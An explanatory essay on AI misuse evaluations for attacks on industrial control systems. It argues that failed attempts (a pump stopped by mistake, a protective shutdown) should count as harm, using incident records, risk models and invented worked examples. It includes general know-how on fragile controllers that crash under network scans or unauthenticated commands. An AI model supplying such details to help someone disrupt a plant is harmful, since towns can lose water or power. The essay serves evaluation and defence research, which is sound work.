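# Harm from failed AI-assisted attacks on physical infrastructure, and whether misuse evaluations should count it

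## Why a failed attack on a control system can still do harm

A misuse evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps people cause serious harm. In cybersecurity, the test designer usually sets a goal, such as control of a machine on a simulated network, and records whether the attempt reaches it. This works well enough for data theft, because an attacker who never gets the files has usually done little damage, but less well for attacks on the computers that run water plants, power stations and factories. Suppose an attacker using an AI system tries to change how a water plant treats its water, but makes a mistake that stops the plant from pumping. The attacker has missed the goal, but the town is short of water. Should an evaluation that reproduces the attempt record a failure or a harm?

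Sabin (2026) wrote in the October Axios article *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that "even an unsuccessful attack attempt could disrupt essential operations", because industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands. The article reports tests by the security company Frenos, which counted completed attack plans, not disruption. Sabin gives no case or figure to support the claim, so it has to be judged by how the equipment works and what has happened at real sites.

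In August 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to scout industrial controllers in the United States and to develop ways of attacking them (NSA, 2026). In Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), security specialists said that AI had cut the time and expertise attackers need to understand specialised equipment, without fundamentally changing how they break in. The same article described the disruption from that summer's wave of attacks as limited. Water pressure changed in some towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. A British power plant reportedly shut down for four days, with no effect on the country's wider supply.

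### What operational technology does

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes. Industrial control systems are the main kind, but the standard American reference, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), also includes building automation, transport systems and the electronics that control access to doors and gates. Its publisher, the US standards institute NIST, began revising it in January with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), but the 2023 edition is still the latest final version.

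A pumping station that keeps a hilltop tank full is one example of a control system. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer often called a PLC (programmable logic controller). The controller compares the reading with a target, the set point, and starts or stops the pump. The level changes, the sensor sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats. This is called a control loop. Control loops run continuously while the process is running, and each cycle can take from milliseconds to minutes. An operator, perhaps in a control room many miles away, watches the level on a screen and can change the set point. If the automation fails, someone can run the pump by hand.

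Some sites also have a safety system, which is separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. At the pumping station, this might be a device that stops the pump when the pressure in the pipe rises too high, regardless of the controller's instructions. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants have much more elaborate safety systems. Engineers traditionally kept the safety system physically separate from the control system so that a fault in one would leave the other working, but in some newer designs the two exchange data. A protective shutdown is a stop that a safety system triggers or operators order to prevent worse harm.

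### Why control equipment copes badly with the unexpected

A burst of odd traffic can do more harm to a controller than to an office computer, which will usually just slow down, or freeze until someone restarts it. A controller has to finish its task on time in every cycle, and it may have little memory or computing power to spare. It is also likely to be old. Stouffer and colleagues put the working life of operational technology (OT) components at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, against three to five for office equipment. Early OT used specialised hardware and software on isolated networks, but owners have since connected much of it to office systems and the internet. Stouffer and colleagues urge "extreme caution" even with the routine scans that administrators use to list the devices on a network, because a scan can make a device unstable or disturb the process it controls. In one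 accident, such a scan set a robot arm swinging.

Wrong instructions can also do harm, because many of the protocols that OT devices use cannot check who sent a message. A device may therefore act on an instruction from anyone who can reach it, moving a valve or a motor. If this spoils a batch, the factory cannot restore it from a copy, as an office worker could with a deleted file.

Owners cannot easily solve this problem by modernising their systems. The vendor and the plant must both test software changes thoroughly, and planned outages need days or weeks of notice. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer for the city of Waco, Texas, told the American broadcaster NPR that the manufacturer has to certify each fix and that sometimes there is no fix (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Maintenance can also cause accidents. Stouffer and colleagues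 list one in which a security patch to the equipment controlling a large engineering oven at NASA led to a fire that destroyed spacecraft hardware and burned for three and a half hours before anyone discovered it.

A restart can take far longer than the fault that made it necessary. Pumping stations, substations and pipeline valves are often a long drive from the nearest engineer, and someone may have to inspect the equipment before it runs again. After an intrusion, the site may also be unsafe to enter. In *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, issued with agencies from eight other countries, Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) asks operators whether they would send staff to a site where safety depends on software, knowing that an intruder has been on the network. The centre adds that there is no quick, large-scale way to verify that such a system is back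 in a safe state. Restoring from backups may not solve the problem, because an intruder with enough time could have altered those too.

Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, experienced a mild version of this in late July 2026, during a coordinated attack on water systems in several states. According to McLaughlin, a water operator found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. Crews took the plant offline while they looked for the cause, and the city asked residents to conserve water and drew on a storage tank. Workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump. The disruption would have lasted longer in a town without a full tank, or without anyone on hand who knew how to run the pump.

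### Outcomes, and the difference between progress and harm

A clean success is an attempt that achieves the goal set by the attacker or test designer. A harmful failure misses the goal but still causes disruption, damage, injury or a costly shutdown. A harmless failure misses the goal and has no physical or operational effect.

An attack is a clean success if its result matches the attacker's goal, however much or little damage it does. An intruder who only wanted to look around, and did, has had a clean success without breaking anything; Stouffer and colleagues describe one multi-year espionage campaign against the energy sector as exploratory. The attackers who cut power to more than 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 presumably also achieved their goal.

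How to classify the Braham attack depends on what the attackers wanted, which the public record does not settle. They succeeded briefly if they wanted to stop pumps, but if they wanted to make the water unsafe or cut it off for days, they failed and did some harm in the process. McLaughlin writes that the hackers failed to compromise the water supply but succeeded in producing headlines and uncertainty. Real incidents are often hard to classify because attackers seldom publish their aims, and those who boast in public are unreliable. A test is easier to classify because its designer has written down the goal. But to tell a harmful failure from a harmless one, the designer must also have decided what counts as disruption and have a way to observe it.

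Some evaluations give partial credit for the steps an attempt completes towards its goal. This score measures progress rather than harm, so an attempt that scores higher can do less harm. In a ten-step test that begins in a utility's office network and ends at the pumping station, one attempt might complete eight steps and get stuck, scoring 80 percent without affecting the pump. Another might complete two steps, stray onto the control network while looking for something else, and accidentally stop the pump, cutting off the water but scoring only 20 percent.

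WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes a real example of the first of these patterns. Attackers used AI to build a large set of hacking tools and look for routes into a water utility's control systems, but they never got in. The security company Dragos found no evidence that they had compromised any operational system. The attackers got far on the scale of progress, but as far as anyone can tell, they never affected the water supply.

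Partial credit is still useful as evidence about capability. A rising score is an early sign that clean successes may follow, and developers have good reason to want that warning. But harm is a change in the plant, so a test can detect it only if the test includes a real or simulated plant and someone measures the plant's state.

### Where unintended harm comes from

Unplanned harm can come from the attacker's mistakes, from protective responses by machines or operators, and from effects on systems the attacker did not target.

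*Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, a December 2025 joint advisory from the FBI, CISA, NSA and foreign partners, describes loosely organised groups that break into poorly protected control equipment, mostly for publicity. According to the agencies, these groups intend physical damage but often misunderstand the processes they try to disrupt, and lack the engineering knowledge to predict what their changes will do. Victims most often reported a temporary loss of view, meaning that operators could no longer follow the process on their screens and had to intervene by hand. Even that can be expensive, because the owner may have to pay for the downtime and for a programmer to restore the controllers. The agencies also report physical damage in some cases, but no injuries.

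These groups' ignorance probably explains much of why they have so little consistent effect. It also means that nobody, including the attackers, can predict which intrusion will cause damage. The groups' own claims are not a reliable basis for a count, because the agencies found them regularly false or exaggerated.

A protective response can cause another kind of harm. Safety systems act on readings, which can be wrong. Stouffer and colleagues describe a 2008 incident, involving no attacker, in which safety systems at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia treated the after-effects of a software update on a single computer as a real hazard and forced a 48-hour emergency shutdown. In 2017, attackers tampered with a safety system at a Saudi petrochemical plant, and it shut down the process. People also order shutdowns on incomplete information. When criminals encrypted Colonial Pipeline's office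 computers in May 2021, the company stopped more than 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline to contain any potential damage, though investigators had found no evidence that the attack directly affected the control systems.

ASD's ACSC (2026) recommends this kind of caution. It urges operators to build the capability to isolate vital control systems from all other networks during an incident, but warns that doing so forces staff into manual work and can affect other utilities that rely on the connection. A protective shutdown is a loss compared with an ordinary day, but that loss may be small compared with what would have happened had the process kept running. Investigators also cannot always tell whether the attackers or the operators caused a shutdown. Some of the groups in the hacktivist advisory claim to have switched off operators' screens, but FBI, CISA and NSA think the operators may have switched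 them off themselves while responding.

An attack can also disrupt systems that were never its target. Stouffer and colleagues classify incidents partly by whether they were directed at OT or OT stopped because something it relied on had failed. In March 1997 a teenager in Worcester, Massachusetts, disabled part of the telephone network. The airport's control tower lost its phones, its main radio transmitter and a transmitter that activated the runway lights, and 600 homes and businesses in a nearby town lost their phone service. In August 2003 a computer virus at the Florida headquarters of the rail company CSX reportedly shut down signalling across the eastern United States and delayed long-distance trains by four to six hours. An account of what the attacker was trying to do would leave out both the telephone customers and the rail passengers.

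Braham may also have been an incidental victim. Its mayor, Nate George, told McLaughlin that the attackers were looking for internet access points and vulnerable technology anywhere, not targeting Braham in particular. After the pump stopped, the crew took the whole plant offline to find out why. We can only guess how much of the downtime was due to the attack and how much to this precaution.

A test of an AI system will detect some of these kinds of harm more readily than others. The log of the AI's actions will show its own mistakes. A protective shutdown can occur in the test only if the designer has included a safety system or someone to play the operator. Harm to an airport that depends on the telephone exchange will appear in the results only if the simulation includes the airport.

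## The argument for counting failed attempts, and the objections

Once a test can detect a harmful failure, someone has to decide how much weight to give it. Risk analysts usually work with expected harm, which means multiplying the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For attacks on control systems over, say, a year, the sum would be:

Expected harm = number of attempts × (chance of clean success × its harm + chance of harmful failure × its harm)

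Harmless failures add nothing to the sum. Calculating it requires five numbers, and a test that reports only a success rate provides one of them.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A clean success causes 10 units of harm and a harmful failure causes 2. Attackers can use either of two AI models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of clean success | 2% | 10% |
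| Chance of harmful failure | 20% | 5% |
| Harm per attempt from clean successes | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Harm per attempt from harmful failures | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Total harm per attempt | 0.6 | 1.1 |

If we count only successful attacks, Model B is five times as harmful as Model A. If we also count the harm from failed attacks, Model B is still more harmful, but less than twice as harmful. The ranking reverses only if a harmful failure causes more than about 5.3 units of harm, or just over half as much as a clean success.

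How much harm a failed attack can do depends on what the attacker wanted. Someone who sets out to destroy equipment and only causes a brief shutdown has probably done much less harm than intended. But a failed attempt at spying can do more immediate harm than a successful one. In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Cary and Cebul (2020) mention a program for gathering information about industrial networks that reportedly caused an accidental emergency shutdown at a plant in 2014. Had the program worked as intended, the plant would have kept running, although what the spies learned might have helped with a later attack.

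The number of attempts matters too. Suppose that without AI, attackers make 20 attempts a year, each with a 1 percent chance of clean success and a 10 percent chance of harmful failure. Each attempt causes an average of 0.3 units of harm, for a yearly total of 6. If Model A becomes available and the attackers make 40 attempts a year with it, the total rises to 24, an increase of 18. An analyst who counted only successes would see harm rise from 2 to 8, an increase of 6, and would miss two-thirds of the added harm.

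Evaluators call this kind of difference uplift, meaning the change an AI system makes in what people can do or in the harm expected from them. They often express uplift as a ratio, and omitting failures can leave that ratio unchanged or exaggerate it. Harm rises fourfold with Model A whether or not the analyst counts failures, because the model doubles both chances. With 40 attempts using Model B, harm from successes alone rises twentyfold, from 2 to 40, but total harm rises only about sevenfold, from 6 to 44. The success-only figure exaggerates the proportional increase because it leaves out the harm that unaided attackers were already doing by mistake. A regulator with a limit in dollars needs the amounts of harm, which an analyst who leaves out failures will always understate.

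### What published risk models count

Several published risk models turn AI test results into estimates of harm from cyberattacks. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, both with and without AI, and take the difference. The formula has no term for harm from failed attempts. Their main evidence of capability is a test involving a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Two AI models released in April 2026 each completed 22 steps on average, but one finished the whole attack in two of ten attempts and the other in six of ten. Only the complete attacks count as successes. This simplification is reasonable for a corporate network, where an attack that stalls halfway may do little damage. Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameter values as illustrative.

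*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed work. It presents nine risk models, two of them about sabotage of electricity utilities. Each has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the economic damage per successful attack. In these models, an attack is a series of steps, each of which either succeeds or fails, and the attacker has to succeed at every one.

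Many attempts count as failures under this structure. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of success at each of ten steps will complete all ten about 35 percent of the time. The other 65 percent of attempts add nothing to the estimated damage. Many of them would be harmless to a power grid, because the attacker would get stuck in the utility's office network, but an attacker who fails at the last step may already be sending instructions to equipment.

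Murray and colleagues discuss this weakness in their limitations section. They write that a step can partly fail, that this could raise the victim's recovery costs, and that future work should represent such effects. They add that this would be difficult because attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations.

The selection of scenarios in the SaferAI work also affects how much failure it could capture. The researchers dropped hobbyist hackers attacking critical infrastructure, on the grounds that hobbyists are generally unable to do so, but they were thinking of successful attacks. The American agencies' advisory on pro-Russia hacktivists, published the same month, described groups with little engineering knowledge that had still got into control equipment.

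The other choice was to have a language model make most of the estimates. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight, including both utility scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead attackers or get in their way. The researchers think the simulated experts' overly narrow ranges also contributed. In these risk models, misleading an attacker only lowers the risk, but at a water plant it could cause the attacker to stop the pump.

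Risk models could count failed attempts using existing mathematics. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the general method behind the nine models, defines harm as the result of a completed chain of events. But it also describes event trees, which engineers have long used to analyse accidents. An event tree starts with a single event and branches into its possible consequences. For example, a tree could start with an intruder reaching a plant's control network, with branches for an attack that works as intended, an accidental stoppage, a protective shutdown and no effect. Each branch would have its own probability and cost.

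In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research institute GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) assess the risk by combining attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage an attack would do. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. The report leaves out attacks that cause physical damage, but one of its examples shows how costly a botched attack can be. The 2017 worm WannaCry did not work properly, and its creators had accidentally included an off switch, which a researcher found seven hours into the attack. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it still cost $1 billion to $4 billion. The losses from a botched attack are therefore part of the evidence for what future successful attacks might cost.

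The same figures also show the limits of the argument. Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of WannaCry and a second worm, NotPetya, could have done damage on the order of $100 billion. If so, WannaCry did a few percent of its potential damage, far below the half at which the ranking in the worked example would reverse. However, a typical successful attack would do less damage than the worst case, and both worms damaged data rather than industrial equipment.

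Guidance without numbers tends to take the same approach. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, advises developers to identify the stages at which an attacker would need AI help "for an attack to succeed". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates harm caused by an AI model's capability from harm caused by its failure, and puts cyberattacks in the first category. It recommends capability evaluations for the first category and work on making AI trustworthy for the second. An attack that goes wrong because the AI gave bad advice fits neither category well, since the attacker intended harm but the harm that occurred came from the AI's incompetence.

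### Objections to counting failures

Engineers might object that safety systems exist to keep anyone's mistakes, including an attacker's, from becoming disasters. The 2017 attack on the Saudi petrochemical plant supports this objection. According to Cary and Cebul, an error in the attackers' code caused a short shutdown with no lasting damage, and without that error the attackers could have damaged the plant physically. Hackers also can't reach some protections, because they are mechanical and have no network connection.

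This is a good reason to treat many harmful failures as causing little harm, but not as causing none. A stopped plant loses production, and its customers may lose their supply. Safety systems can also turn a clean success into a harmful failure, as when a protective shutdown stops an attack that would have wrecked equipment. An evaluation that counts only successes would reflect the damage the safety system prevented but not the harm from the shutdown.

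Failures can also help by alerting defenders. The accidental shutdown in 2014 reportedly led to the discovery of the spying program, which may have protected other plants. In the worked example, a harmful failure does 2 units of harm and a clean success does 10, so the warnings would offset the harm if one harmful failure in five prevented a clean success elsewhere. That could happen after a widely publicised attack, but it is less likely if the victim keeps the incident quiet or the operators mistake the stoppage for an ordinary fault.

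More warnings do not always make defenders more alert either. Cary and Cebul note that operators who see many false alarms may start to ignore them, and that a flood of simultaneous alarms contributed to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The objection also applies to risk models that count only successes, because a successful attack alerts defenders too, often more than a failed one does. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their nine models do not examine in any detail how defenders might respond to attackers' use of AI.

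Another objection is that counting small outages will distract evaluators from catastrophes. AI developers have limited staff for testing, and the safety thresholds in their policies and in recent laws mostly concern very large harms. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes rules for when an AI model should refuse a request, notes that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of total harm. It measures risk by the harm an action would do if the attacker completed it.

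The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose that each attempt in the worked example also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster causing 100,000 units of harm. That would add 10 units of expected harm per attempt, compared with 0.4 from Model A's harmful failures. Anyone who believed this risk existed would be right to spend most of their effort on it.

But the objection assumes that failures are always small, and an attacker who does not understand a process cannot be relied on to limit the damage. Halstead and Righetti write that NotPetya's designers meant to limit the damage to Ukraine. They cite a study that put the losses at $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars without counting any Ukrainian companies. Eight firms that the worm hit directly lost $1.8 billion of that, and businesses that depended on them lost the rest. NotPetya probably achieved its aim in Ukraine, so it would not count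 as a failed attack, but it gives some idea of how far harm can go beyond an attacker's plan.

Evaluators could deal with the problem by reporting large and small harms separately. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, because an average can hide rare disasters. Evaluators could set that amount high enough to exclude brief outages but still include any failed attack that caused serious harm.

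The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can simulate the harm credibly. Cary and Cebul describe a water-treatment testbed where researchers had tried attacks developed with machine learning. It lacked the offline mechanical protections that might have reduced or prevented the damage at a real plant, so its results may have overstated the harm. A simulation can also understate it. If modern software represents an old controller, the software may keep running under traffic that would have frozen the real device. Evaluators would then record a failed attack as harmless when it would have cut off a real town's water. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

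Success rates have a similar problem, since an AI system that breaks into a simulated network may fail against a real company with alert defenders. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not directly measure success in real attacks, but they use it because they know of no better public evidence. Failures are harder to simulate than successes. A designer can build a test around one goal and make that part realistic, but an attempt can go wrong anywhere, including in parts of the plant that the designer modeled only roughly.

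It would therefore be premature to put a dollar figure on each failed attempt in a test. Evaluators could instead record whether the simulated process stopped, whether a safety system acted, and how long recovery took. Analysts could then ask how costly a harmful failure would have to be to change their conclusion. In the worked example, they would only need to know whether the cost was above or below 5.3 units. SaferAI's researchers say in an online discussion of their work, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, that they are working on including results from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks and defences, and analysis of the transcripts of AI systems' actions. Both might reveal damage that a success rate leaves out.

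Finally, a measure that includes failures could make a weak AI model look worse than a strong one, which seems perverse and might tempt a developer to improve its score by making the model a better hacker. Doing so would usually make the score worse. In the worked example, turning a harmful failure into a clean success raises the harm from 2 units to 10. The developer could improve the score only by making failures harmless or preventing attempts, and both would be real improvements.

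The exception is an attack whose goal is less harmful than the likely accident, as with the spying program. There, a more skilful AI model would do less immediate harm. But its skill would also be a warning about what attackers could do next, so the success rate should remain a separate measure of capability rather than be folded into a single score. The result also depends on what an evaluator compares the weak model with. Model A does less harm per attempt than Model B, but twice as much as the unaided attackers in the example, and the comparison with unaided attackers shows how much harm releasing Model A would add. If attackers can choose between the two models, they will probably abandon Model A because it keeps failing, which would reduce its share of the attempts.

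### Whether AI makes attackers fail less often

Counting failures can also make AI look less dangerous. Suppose AI helps the unaided attackers in the example avoid mistakes. They still make 20 attempts a year, but their chance of clean success rises from 1 to 1.5 percent and their chance of harmful failure falls from 10 to 2 percent. Harm from successes rises from 2 units to 3, while total harm falls from 6 to 3.8. An evaluator who counts failures has to accept results like this too.

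In 2020, Cary and Cebul thought machine learning could help the most capable attackers build a working model of a plant and rehearse on it, so that fewer of their attacks would fail. They expected less skilled attackers to gain little, because these attackers would still have to get into the plant, steal the necessary data and write code for its specialised equipment. Their brief was based on laboratory research and past attacks, since there was no record of attackers using AI in this way that could show whether their failure rate had changed.

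The prediction about less skilled attackers now looks wrong. Cary and Cebul were writing two years before ChatGPT, when using machine learning for an attack itself required expertise. Specialists quoted by Axios say that by 2026 AI had reduced the expertise attackers need. It is still plausible that skilled attackers will make fewer mistakes, but wider access to AI may also bring in people who make many.

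Halstead and Righetti offer some evidence that such people exist. Between 1998 and 2005, when computer security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Better security has since put this out of their reach, but it may not have made them less willing. Based on a small survey, Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are about a million hobbyist hackers in the world, and between 100 and 1,000 groups at the level of well-known criminal gangs. If AI led one hobbyist in a thousand to try attacking a control system, there would be about 1,000 new attackers, at least as many as there are groups at that level.

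Other evidence that AI is lowering the barrier is weaker. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant reported that tests of AI projects showed a strong trend towards lower entry barriers for cybercriminals, but this is one person's impression and concerns cybercrime in general. The SaferAI models also mostly showed AI increasing the number of attacks, but the estimates behind them came largely from simulated experts.

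AI assistance may not bring in many newcomers. Halstead and Righetti point out that an attack on critical infrastructure requires a much broader range of skills than a worm does, so an AI system that helps with only one of them may not be enough. This argument is strong for clean successes but weaker for harmful failures, because a person may need many skills to take control of a water plant but far fewer to shut it down by accident. The skills newcomers lack might be the ones that would have kept them from causing an outage.

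Both changes could happen at once, and then the rate of harmful failure alone would be misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original attackers still make 20 attempts a year, but AI doubles their chance of clean success to 2 percent and halves their chance of harmful failure to 5 percent. Newcomers make another 60 attempts a year, never succeed, and fail harmfully 10 percent of the time. The overall rate of harmful failure falls from 10 percent to just under 9, but the expected number of harmful failures rises from two a year to seven, and total harm triples from 6 units to 18.

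## Outages caused by network scans and authorised tests

People have accidentally stopped industrial equipment, sometimes just by listing the devices on a network. These accidents show how fragile the equipment is, regardless of an attacker's aims or skill. Three often-repeated cases come from Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US government. Duggan (2005) used them in *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* to warn penetration testers, who are authorised to try to break into systems to find their weaknesses.

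In one case, a nine-foot robot arm swung through about 180 degrees when someone scanned the live network, although its controller was on standby. A person was in the room but out of reach. At a chip factory, an inventory scan froze the system that controlled production and ruined about $50,000 worth of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. In the third case, consultants hired to test a gas utility's office network strayed into a part that was directly connected to the control system, which locked up. The utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours. Customers lost service for that time, but Duggan does not say how many.

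The gas outage was the only case that came from a hired security test, and the only one in which the harm reached the public. The consultants were not supposed to touch the control system. The robot arm case is hard to classify because the arm moved dangerously but hurt nobody and broke nothing. A test designer would have to decide whether near misses count as harm.

### Similar entries in the RISI database

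The Repository of Industrial Security Incidents (RISI), a public database, lists at least five incidents caused by scans, audits or penetration tests. In 1995 an IT audit crashed controllers at an American food or drink company. Two entries from 1998 describe a scan that moved a nine-foot robot arm and another that froze a process control system. In 2002 a penetration test locked up a gas utility's control system, and in 2005 a scan disabled a firewall on a control network in Britain's oil industry. RISI also has a 1999 entry for a reactor computer that crashed during a test for the millennium bug, which was not a security test.

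Three of the five entries closely match the Sandia cases. The two sources therefore probably describe five events between them, not eight.

There may be a sixth case. In Food Engineering's *Keeping your manufacturing network systems safe* (2009), the security consultant Eric Byres described a bakery where the IT staff ran a test without realising that it also reached 20 controllers. The whole plant closed for a day and lost a million dollars in production. Byres was one of the database's founders, so he may have been describing the 1995 audit.

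The database began in 2001 at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, under another name. According to Johnson (2007), in *Trends in security incidents in the SCADA and process industries*, companies could send in a report form, and staff also gathered accounts from the internet, conferences and trade publications. They investigated each incident and rated the report on a four-point scale from confirmed to hoax. When Byres and Lowe wrote an early review, *The Myths and Facts behind Cyber Security Risks for Industrial Control Systems*, the staff had logged 41 incidents and thrown out seven as hoaxes or urban legends. According to Infracritical's *Project SCIDMARK*, a rival database project, the original work ended in 2006 and was revived in about 2008. RISI was last updated on 28 January 2015, and its site still carries a notice that updating is on hold.

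Scans and tests make up a small part of the collection. The five entries above would be about 2 percent of the 242 incidents in the database when Ogie (2017) analysed it for *Cyber Security Incidents on Critical Infrastructure and Industrial Networks*. Ogie classed 18 percent of the incidents as unintended disruption of a service. He names penetration tests and IT audits among the causes, along with lightning, incompatible software updates and poor training, but does not count them separately.

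### Why the record gives no failure rate

That 2 percent is a share of reported incidents, not the chance that a scan will do harm. Calculating that chance requires the total number of scans, and nobody files a report about a scan that did nothing. Five accidents would be a rate of 1 percent if there had been 500 scans, but one in a million if there had been 5 million.

The number of accidents is uncertain too. Operators of business crime databases told Byres and Lowe that such collections typically catch fewer than one event in ten. If that held here, five recorded accidents would mean at least 50 real ones. Johnson reports that only 14 of the 197 Fortune 500 companies with significant manufacturing or infrastructure operations sent in reports, some only sporadically, and that incidents took 13 months on average to reach the database. Control Global's *Why do cybersecurity organizations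 refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?* claims that its writer has recorded nearly 20 million control system incidents, but the database is private, so nobody else can check what it counts.

An entry in RISI does not independently confirm an incident. The oldest entry blames a CIA program for the explosion of a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, but Ogie notes that some sources blame poor construction. Infracritical compared RISI's entry on a fatal 1999 pipeline rupture in Washington State with the official accident investigation. The investigators had published their source documents, while RISI gave only a few short descriptive fields. The scan and audit cases have no public investigation to compare them with. The accounts of the robot arm, the wafers and the gas outage are plausible, and a national laboratory published them, but they are anecdotes, and Duggan names no companies,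 places or dates.

Laboratory tests avoid part of this problem because the researchers record the devices that survive. *(No) Security in Automation!?* (Lüders, 2008) reports 53 tests at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, on more than thirty controllers and power supplies from seven manufacturers, some with several versions of their built-in software. The device crashed in 17 percent of the tests that used a standard office security scan, or about nine of the 53. Newer versions of the software often did better. In some additional tests, controllers exchanging data continuously, as they would in a working plant, were much more likely to lose communication.

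A plant's outage rate can differ from the crash rate of its individual devices. If each of the bakery's 20 controllers had a 17 percent chance of crashing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one crash would be 1 − 0.83^20, or about 98 percent. If the controllers were identical and all crashed or survived together, the chance would be only 17 percent, but all 20 would crash at once. The harm would also depend on what the controllers were running at the time and whether the bakery could manage without them.

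### Whether current equipment still fails this way

*Risk-Based Safety Scoping of Adversary-Centric Security Testing on Operational Technology* (Staves, Gouglidis and colleagues, 2024) reports tests at Lancaster University on a real controller and a real operator panel connected to a simulated water tank. Three common security tools put the controller into an error state. It stopped communicating with the panel, the pump and the valve, and the researchers had to cut its power and reset it. Changing the controller's program prevented the failure with two of the tools, but the researchers found no remedy for the third. The tools did not harm the operator panel, which had better hardware and ran a version of Windows.

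These results come from one controller, and Staves and colleagues write that manufacturers' newer product lines can handle more. In earlier tests on devices from several manufacturers, they found that some tools consistently caused a severe loss of availability but most did not. Controllers also do not always recover, as when an AI experiment destroyed one in 2026.

CERN has also kept testing, and its security office's article *Computer Security*, abridged from the proceedings of a 2025 conference, describes control modules that stopped working when they received malformed traffic. In some cases, staff had to reload a module's built-in software to restart it. The office thinks the complexity, timelines and security of control systems have not changed much in 20 years. But these modules were custom designs, so their failures are weak evidence about the controllers a water utility would buy.

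Security companies disagree about how dangerous scans and tests still are. Tierney (2026), in *You can pen test OT networks without breaking them*, writes that some of the famous outage stories are real, some are apocryphal, and most have changed beyond recognition in retelling. Tierney's firm tests live systems in gas, electricity, water, shipping and manufacturing, and says it has never caused a failure, but it still regards some controllers, safety systems and older devices as fragile. *Operational technology (OT)*, published by the scanning software vendor runZero, argues that the industry should stop accepting such fragility as normal. It quotes a competitor's manual, which warns customers that ordinary office scans may make industrial devices "crash or reboot". Both companies profit if owners believe careful scanning is safe.

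Tierney does not give the number of tests. Even if a firm had done 100 tests without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

*Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (October 2026) still describes active scanning as a severe disruption risk for industrial controllers, especially older ones. Its literature review cites earlier work for this claim, so the paper shows that academic advice remains cautious but adds no new evidence about the equipment.

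### The precautions testers take

Duggan's main advice in 2005 was to send no test traffic to a working control system. Testers could get most of the same information by reading network records, tracing the cables, listening to existing traffic, or testing a duplicate system. Duggan also said that operators had to know a test was under way and that, if the process could be run by hand, someone able to do so had to be present.

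Tierney's firm does send traffic to live systems, but in stages. It starts by reading documents and talking to the people who run the plant, and goes further only when a device has tolerated the previous stage. The testers and the client agree beforehand which devices, networks and techniques are off limits, and these always include safety systems that are protecting a running process. During the work, the testers stay in contact with the control room, and anyone involved can stop the test. The testers check the equipment before and after, and save riskier work for planned shutdowns or the laboratory.

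Staves and colleagues interviewed five people who work on industrial systems or their security, and learned that some sites go five to ten years between planned maintenance shutdowns. At some plants only the vendor has the network diagrams, so the owner cannot tell testers what they might disturb. Staves and colleagues suggest trying each tool on a testbed first and banning any that causes a failure with no known remedy. But they rate a physical testbed as less accurate than a live plant, and a digital twin (a software copy of the plant) as less accurate still.

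Precautions like these make it harder to compare accidents over time. If testers have learned to leave fragile controllers alone, accidents will become rarer even if the controllers are as fragile as ever. RISI is no longer updated, but even if it were, a lack of recent entries would be weak evidence that equipment had improved.

### How far a tester's accident stands in for an attack

A controller that freezes during an audit will also freeze if an intruder sends it the same traffic. The accidents therefore support the argument that people can shut down a plant without intending to and without understanding how the plant works. The U.S. Department of Energy (2011) warned that security measures designed for office computers could disrupt power about as badly as a deliberate attack.

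The old accidents are a better guide to the risk from unskilled attackers than the safety record of today's specialist testers. The bakery's IT staff did not know that their test would reach the controllers, and the gas utility's consultants strayed onto the control system. An intruder with a stolen password and no engineering knowledge would be in much the same position, whereas Tierney's testers know which devices to avoid and can ask the plant's staff.

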